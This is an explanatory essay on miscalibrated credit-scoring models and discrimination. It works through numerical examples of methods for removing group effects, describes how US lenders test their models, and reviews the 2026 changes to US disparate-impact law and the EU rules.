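A blind model also averages a(x) and b(x), but it weights them by each group's share of the people with that file. It therefore raises the estimate for any file that is common in the riskier group. Pope and Sydnor prevent this by using the same weights for every file.

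In the earlier example of the divided city, 160 members of group A and 40 of group B live on the north side, and 40 members of A and 760 of B live on the south side. If this time living on the north side itself adds two percentage points to everyone's risk of default, group A defaults at 16% in the north and 14% in the south, and group B defaults at 11% in the north and 9% in the south.

| Model | Estimate, north | Estimate, south | Average error for A | Average error for B |
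|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, with neighbourhood | 15% | 9.25% | −1.75 points | +0.44 points |
| Blind, neighbourhood deleted | 10.4% | 10.4% | −5.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Group averaged out | 12% | 10% | −4 points | +1 point |
| Aware | 16% for A, 11% for B | 14% for A, 9% for B | 0 | 0 |

The blind model adds 5.75 points for living on the north side. Two of those points reflect the real effect of the neighbourhood, and the other 3.75 arise because the neighbourhood stands in for group membership. Averaging removes the 3.75 points and keeps the two, whereas deleting the neighbourhood variable removes both. Pope and Sydnor claim this advantage over banning contentious variables outright.

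But averaging also more than doubles the blind model's average error for each group. The blind model picks up part of the difference between A and B from where people live, and averaging discards that information. The average member of A lives on a side of the city where 65% of residents belong to A, so the blind model gives A's risk a weight of 65% and underestimates it by 0.35 × 5, or 1.75 points. Averaging sets that weight to 20% everywhere, so the underestimate becomes 0.8 × 5, or 4 points. Members of a group tend to have files that are common in that group, so if the gap in risk is the same for every file, averaging can never reduce either group's average error.

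The averaged estimates can even be wrong for everyone with the same score. For example, north-side residents get an estimate of 12%, but 15% of them default. What insurers call discrimination-free prices use this kind of average and have the same problem. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) note in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that such prices typically fail auto-calibration, meaning that customers who pay the same premium don't cost the insurer that amount on average.

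The weights are partly a matter of choice. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) allows either the population shares or some other "socially justified" set of weights. With population shares, the estimates for a very small group will be close to the majority's. If A made up 1% of the people with identical files, its members would get an estimate of 9.05%.

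In the fintech audit, averaging out race would probably have made prices even more favourable to Black borrowers. Averaging out gender might have changed little. If men's and women's credit files are similar, the blind model's weights are already close to the population shares, so averaging would leave women's risk overestimated.

The first step of Pope and Sydnor's method can also help find proxies. An auditor fits one model with the protected attribute and one without it, then checks how much the weight on a suspected proxy changes. In the city, the weight on neighbourhood falls from 5.75 points to two. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this test to zip-code-level quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The change in weight was not statistically significant for any insurer under the standard formula. Huang and Hooker argue that this formula overstates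 the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Under their corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it also exceeded their threshold for size. These results show that neighbourhood can stand in for race in real prices, but not whether removing its influence would bring those prices closer to risk.

### Changing how the model learns

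In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used public data from a global fintech lender to simulate the effects of three sets of laws. The first let lenders collect gender data and use it in their models, the second let them collect it but not use it as a model input, and the third banned both (Smith School of Business, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, 2022).

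Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. This happened in traditional models such as logistic regression because of omitted-variable bias, and in machine-learning models because leaving out gender changed how the researchers' procedure constructed and selected the other inputs. The machine-learning models still discriminated less than the traditional ones.

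Kelley and colleagues also tested corrections that use gender only while the model is being developed. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination, and so did considering gender when choosing the model's settings. Balancing moves the error between groups. In the 1,000-file example, if the lender trains on 200 people from each group, the blind estimate rises to 11.5%, as it did when A's share of applicants grew to half. This time the applicants haven't changed, so the lender expects 115 defaults when there will be 100. Balancing would have changed little in the fintech audit, because women and men held similar numbers of loans.

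Discrimination fell further when the researchers inferred each applicant's gender and used the result in the model. This slightly raised profit and barely affected accuracy. But a lender that does this is still using gender, and inferred gender contains more errors than recorded gender.

Other methods adjust a model to correct for prejudice in past decisions. Tenev added enough artificial denials to mortgage data to double the denial rate for Hispanic and Latino applicants from its true 9.5%, then compared several of these methods on the data.

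| Method | Predicted denial rate for Hispanic and Latino applicants | AUC against the original decisions, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out ethnicity | 17.3% | 78.4% |
| Average out ethnicity | 13.5% | 78.5% |
| Use the most favourable estimate | 13.6% | 78.5% |
| Penalise differences between groups | 10.9% | 70.4% |

Tenev obtained the most favourable estimate by calculating each applicant's chance of approval as a member of each group and keeping the higher figure. This method worked less well when he added the artificial refusals by neighbourhood, because they then affected applicants of every ethnicity in those areas. It left about two-thirds of the added refusals of Hispanic and Latino applicants in place. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better.

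These results concern faulty training data, but a lender that trains its model on repayment has a different problem. In the 1,000 files, the most favourable estimate is 9% for everyone, which is right for B but five percentage points too low for A. The lender would expect 90 defaults and get 100. If it scaled the estimates up to match the total, everyone's estimate would return to 10%.

In *FINDR*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) built a credit model with a penalty that grows with the distance between two groups' score distributions. The lender can apply it to all applicants, or separately to those who repay and those who default. They chose not to target calibration, which they think is often a poor fairness goal on its own. If the true default rates are 14% for group A and 9% for group B, a lender that forces their average scores to match must misestimate at least one group's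 risk.

### Better data

In the earlier example, the missing predictor was a financial cushion. In both groups, applicants with a cushion defaulted at 6% and those without one at 16%. Bank records might help to show, imperfectly, who has a cushion. Suppose 80% of the people without a cushion have a low average balance, compared with 20% of those with one. Adding this indicator to the file would reduce the underestimate of A's risk from four points to 2.6, and the overestimate of B's from one point to 0.65. So an indicator that is right four times out of five would remove only about a third of the error. Part of that improvement would come from low balances being more common in A, which makes the balance a proxy for group membership as well as evidence of a cushion.

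Rent payments could help with the separate problem of coarse scores. Someone who has never borrowed may have paid rent on time for years. That record could help them get a loan, just as a more detailed file did for the good applicant in the thin-file example.

New data might not reduce the errors much. The fintech platform already used non-traditional information, and the errors were still there. Bank records that mostly reveal income would probably not help much, because income explained little of the gap in the credit-bureau data. Coots and colleagues say it is unclear which extra predictors would close the gap or how feasible it would be to collect them.

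A lender can at least test whether new data have corrected the errors. It would fit one model with the new data alone and another with race and gender added, then compare each model's estimates with actual defaults by group. If adding race and gender no longer changes the calibration, the new data have corrected the errors that race and gender would have corrected. The test requires data on race and gender, but the model that scores applicants doesn't use them.

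### Different cutoffs for poorer neighbourhoods

A lender could also leave its scores alone and change the cutoff. In the Philadelphia Fed working paper *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this using neighbourhood income. They counted an area as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if the area wasn't in a metropolitan one. Using US credit records from 2000 to 2021, they predicted whether people who weren't already in default would fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years.

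In one simulation, a lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. With the most profitable single cutoff, it approved 91% of good borrowers in richer areas but only 85% of those in poorer ones. Lowering the cutoff in poorer areas closed the gap and cost about 0.6% of profit. The lender could more than recover that cost by switching from logistic regression to a machine-learning model at the same time.

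The lower cutoff also led to more defaults. The share of residents of poorer areas who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who would get one and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported loss of profit. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the 9.6 extra repaid loans per 100 residents should more than cover the 1.8 extra defaults. The cost estimate is therefore best read as a sign that the cost was small.

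Lowering the cutoff in poorer areas addresses unequal error rates but not calibration. Someone there whose risk the lender overestimates keeps the same score and, if the lender prices by risk, the same inflated interest rate. The lower cutoff also doesn't help the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones in those areas. Equalising error rates can require a stricter cutoff for one group. In the diabetes data that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied, equal rates of missed cases would require doctors to screen White patients with risks as low as 0.9% but Asian patients only above 2.5%, even though screening is worthwhile for anyone above 1.5%. Meursault and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the cutoff in richer areas unchanged, so no one there lost a loan.

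### What US lenders do

US lenders have checked their models for discrimination for decades, though mostly out of public view. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Every participant from a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. The sample left out small institutions and state regulators, so their practices may differ.

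A lender typically begins by sorting its models by risk and scrutinizes most closely those that approve or price loans. Staff review the inputs for protected attributes and likely proxies, sometimes using green, yellow and red lists of variables. They then measure disparities between groups, usually with adverse impact ratios or the gap in average scores. Most lenders estimate race with BISG, and one engineer said they mostly test for race and sex because regulators have accepted that.

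If the disparity is large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves their purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most participants said they mainly did this by removing one input at a time and refitting the model. Some considered this method outdated for complex models. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and, among those that perform within 1–2% of the best one, choose the model with the smallest disparity.

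Lenders make a business decision about how much accuracy to give up, and many will give up almost none. One participant said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another found it inconsistent that a lender might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

### Would these practices find or fix miscalibration?

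An adverse impact ratio would have misled the fintech platform, because prices alone suggested the opposite of what the audit found. The lender would have looked for an alternative model that lowered Black borrowers' prices, which were already favourable for their risk, and would have seen no reason to investigate women's prices.

Removing inputs one at a time can also reduce the disparity while increasing the error. Suppose the lender in the divided city has a cutoff of 12.5%. With neighbourhood in the model, it approves 20% of A and 95% of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.21. Without neighbourhood, it approves everyone and the ratio rises to 1, but the average underestimate of A's risk grows from 1.75 points to 5.2. The change does help the 40 members of B on the north side, whose 11% risk should already have qualified them.

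Many lenders keep demographic data from the people who build their models, to prevent race from influencing a model's design. At some lenders, modellers can't see the test results either. An engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. One institution gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, in case they use repeated runs to work out the demographic data. These modellers can't check calibration by group. The compliance team could do this check because it has estimates of race and could get scores and repayment records from colleagues.

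One lawyer's institution compares the default rates its model predicts for groups such as Black and White borrowers with their historical default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it wouldn't make the disparities worse. Whether this reveals miscalibration depends on exactly which rates it compares. In the audit, 10.5% of women and 11.8% of men defaulted. Suppose a model that didn't use gender had predicted 10.9% and 11.6%. The predicted gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the real gap of 1.3, so a lender that checked only whether the model widened the gap would approve it. Comparing women's predicted rate with their actual rate would reveal the error. Even then, the lender should check each range of scores separately, because an overestimate for some women can cancel out an underestimate for others.

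Lenders that already build thousands of candidate models could choose the one with the smallest gaps between estimated and actual default rates in each group. They would use demographic data only to compare the models after training, which one firm's lawyers accepted for its own model search. There should be plenty of room to improve, since models with nearly the same AUC can differ noticeably in their calibration for a group.

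Such a search would tend to favour proxies, the inputs that lenders' red lists are meant to exclude, because they reduce a blind model's average errors. In the city, it would choose the model that includes neighbourhood, even though that model has a large error for group B's north-side residents.

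## When is it unlawful?

In the United States, correcting a model's errors can be riskier for a lender than leaving them in place. A lender generally breaks the law if it adds race or gender to its model to make the estimates accurate. If it leaves the errors in place, its risk of losing a lawsuit depends on the kind of loan, who sues, and how courts settle a dispute that federal agencies reopened in 2026.

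### Race and gender as inputs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants "on the basis of" race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Fair Housing Act has a similar ban for home loans. If a model uses race and charges a Black applicant more than a White applicant with the same file, that is disparate treatment, even if the model is accurate. A lender also could not use gender to remove an overcharge to women, because men would then pay more than women with identical files.

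Choosing a stand-in for race is also illegal. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) argues for a narrow reading of ECOA but accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects that trait to correlate with a protected one. A lender that uses neighbourhood because neighbourhood predicts default has no such intent, even if neighbourhood is closely correlated with race.

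ECOA makes a partial exception for age, but none for race or sex. A statistically sound scoring system may consider age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender could therefore use age to correct scores that are slightly too low for older people, an error that Federal Reserve staff found in 2007.

For-profit lenders used to have another option, a special purpose credit programme reserved for people who would probably be refused, or offered worse terms, under their usual standards. Women whose risk a lender overestimated might have qualified. But a 2026 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, described on the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, bars lenders from defining these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. On August 25, seven agencies also withdrew their 2022 guidance on the programmes, according to Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind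 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026).

Lenders have more freedom to use protected attributes for testing. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, normally bars them from asking applicants about race or sex on loans other than mortgages, but it allows these questions in "self-tests" of compliance. The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

Most lenders estimate race with BISG, but the method's legal position is less secure than it was. During the 2026 rulemaking, some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. The agency declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it did not forbid the practice.

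### How a disparate impact claim works

A disparate impact claim has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular policy causes a disparity between groups. The lender can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the need with a smaller disparity.

The fintech audit shows that these steps are awkward to apply to a miscalibrated model. No one has brought these claims against the platform, but the audit's figures suggest how such claims might fare.

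| Step | Claim by Black borrowers | Claim by women |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | They paid 0.8 points more than White borrowers | They paid 0.1 points less than men, but the platform earned 0.8 points more on their loans |
| Business justification | Their higher default rate more than explains the price | Risk does not explain the extra return |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Lower prices would make the mispricing worse | A model with better permitted predictors, if one exists |

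Black borrowers could easily start a claim but would struggle to win it. Women's claims would fail at the first step if a court compared only average prices, so women would have to persuade it to compare people of equal risk. If they succeeded, the rest of their case would be easier.

A lender would struggle to justify a gap in terms between groups if plaintiffs used repayment records to show that its risk estimates were wrong. Coots and colleagues report that US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for unequal terms, and a lender would normally point to those estimates as evidence of it.

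The lender's best reply might be that it already uses the most accurate model the law allows. The Supreme Court also requires plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes a disparity. If the disparity arises because the model leaves out gender, the lender can say that ECOA required the omission. Plaintiffs would do better to challenge something the lender could lawfully change, such as the weight it gives to a short credit history, and to build a model that shows the improvement.

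Courts have rarely had to consider this because earlier pricing cases were mostly about human discretion. In *Ramirez v. GreenPoint Mortgage Funding* (2008), for example, borrowers challenged a policy that let brokers add charges to a risk-based rate. In such a case, a court can treat the risk-based rate as a fair baseline and ask what justifies the added charges. If the model is miscalibrated, the baseline itself is wrong. No court appears to have decided whether that alone is enough for a disparate impact claim.

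### Inputs or outcomes?

Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* that regulating a model's inputs no longer works. She simulated algorithmic pricing with mortgage data and found that permitted inputs can carry so much information about race that removing race guarantees little. Banning proxies, or allowing only approved inputs, fails for similar reasons and makes predictions less accurate. She wants regulators to examine the prices a model produces.

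The divided city example supports her criticism of banning proxies. But an outcome test also has to account for risk, or it would lead to wrong conclusions about prices like the fintech platform's.

Opponents of liability for outcomes say it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so the only reliable protection from liability is to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution forbids the government to demand. The CFPB adds that concern about effects on particular groups might lead a lender to abandon a policy that would expand credit.

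Several commenters told the CFPB that it had given no example of lenders doing this. They also argued that credit, unlike college admissions, isn't zero-sum, because approving one applicant doesn't mean refusing another. That argument is stronger for approvals than for prices, because a lender that cuts one group's rates has to charge someone else more to keep the same overall return.

The agencies' concern has some basis in practice, since some lenders compare thousands of candidate models and choose one with a small racial gap. Whether this counts as disparate treatment is unsettled. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity.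 Comparing models before launch looks more like designing a test than discarding its results.

Lenders will probably find it easier to defend searching for calibration than searching for equal approval rates. Calibration sets the same goal for every group, and reaching it may raise or lower a particular group's prices.

### What the federal agencies changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed its Regulation B rule that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final version, without substantive changes, on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*.

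Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit decisions. The CFPB deleted that sentence and added one stating that ECOA does not provide for such a test. The new official commentary prohibits neutral criteria only when they work as proxies that a lender intentionally designed or applied to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. This prohibition does not cover an unintended error in a blind model.

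The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying heavily on a phrase that bars lenders and landlords from acting to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Court read the phrase as referring to consequences instead of motives. ECOA has no equivalent phrase. The old rule relied on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, and the CFPB says that these can't supply language that Congress left out.

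The strongest point against the CFPB is that *Inclusive Communities* also allowed impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and other property transactions. That section bans discrimination "because of race" and, like ECOA, doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replies that the section has an exemption for property appraisers that would make no sense unless Congress expected impact claims, while ECOA's exemptions concern only disparate treatment.

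Opponents of the rule also point to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, under which courts must consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish between degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct. I think the text favours the agencies, but less strongly than they suggest.

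In 2018, Justice Department lawyers informally advised the CFPB that ECOA could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. In June 2026, the department's lawyers concluded that the law's best reading covers only intentional discrimination. The two positions are compatible because the legal test changed in between. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024).

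The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA, followed on August 7, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law but will continue to pursue disparate treatment. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the FTC also changed its settlements with three car-dealer groups so that it no longer monitors or enforces them.

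The FTC says no appeals court has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB counts two that have, in 1982 and 1987, but says neither analysed the statute's text. A higher court later vacated the 1987 decision on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that ECOA allows these claims without deciding the question.

### What private plaintiffs and states can still claim

Agencies can change their rules and priorities, but only Congress can amend the statutes. The position in late 2026 is roughly as follows.

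| Law | Loans | Can anyone still bring an impact claim? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Private plaintiffs can try, but the CFPB and FTC reject the theory |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and loans for buying, building or repairing a home | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| State law | Varies | Yes, in states that recognise such claims |

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the new rule as effectively eliminating disparate-impact liability under ECOA. That fairly describes enforcement by the CFPB, but applicants can also sue lenders directly. *Loper Bright* helps them because judges no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

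Even a plaintiff who wins that argument may recover nothing. ECOA protects creditors that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. Lenders would probably invoke this defence for loans made while the new rule was in force.

The Fair Housing Act is a firmer basis for a claim, but it doesn't cover most of the lending discussed here. A mortgage applicant could use it to challenge a miscalibrated model. The Act might also cover an unsecured loan used for home repairs, such as a new roof, but not one used to pay off credit cards.

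Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first in federal court in Washington. Its co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test their models for discrimination and stand to lose business because of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and both sides have agreed to seek a ruling without a trial.

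The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. It challenges the changes on disparate impact, special purpose credit programmes and discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the plaintiffs win, the old effects test could return to Regulation B, but a court could also reject the rule on procedural grounds without deciding what ECOA means.

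States can go further than the federal agencies. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules on disparate impact under state law, including in lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down. It argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

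ECOA overrides state laws on credit discrimination only where they conflict with it. A lender could argue that a state disparate-impact law conflicts with ECOA if the lender can't comply without using race, which ECOA forbids. Miscalibration may not create that conflict. If a permitted predictor would reduce the error, the lender can add it without using anyone's race. If no such predictor exists, the plaintiff can't show a lawful alternative, and the lender should win at the third step of the disparate-impact test. The lender's argument is stronger against a regulator that treats any racial gap as a violation.

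In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its scoring model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at the school each had attended. Scoring applicants by school is close to scoring them by neighbourhood. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the school's default rate was a justified input.

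In California, the state's fair housing law covers discriminatory effects in home lending, whatever the lender intended.

### The European Union

European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives apply this test to race and sex in the supply of goods and services, including credit. A lender would presumably defend its model as a way to assess risk, and a borrower could reply that a model that systematically overestimates women's risk is not an appropriate way to do so.

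Accuracy doesn't excuse direct discrimination in Europe either. A lender refused a man credit after scoring him partly on his gender, first language, age and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice, even though the lender had based its scores on statistics.

The EU's highest court also considered a neighbourhood rule in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company, citing tampering, had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had meters they could easily read. The court held that the practice could be discriminatory and that a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma could also complain. By the same logic, the overcharged members of group B on the north side of the divided city might have a claim if the groups were ethnic.

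The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers will have to manage risks, document the system and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't specify whether to prioritize calibration or error-rate balance, so a provider that examines its data carefully may still have to decide which differences count as bias.

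Testing for racial bias is difficult under European data protection law, which generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need the data to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Gender is not specially protected data, so a European lender would face far fewer legal obstacles in checking whether its model overestimates women's risk.
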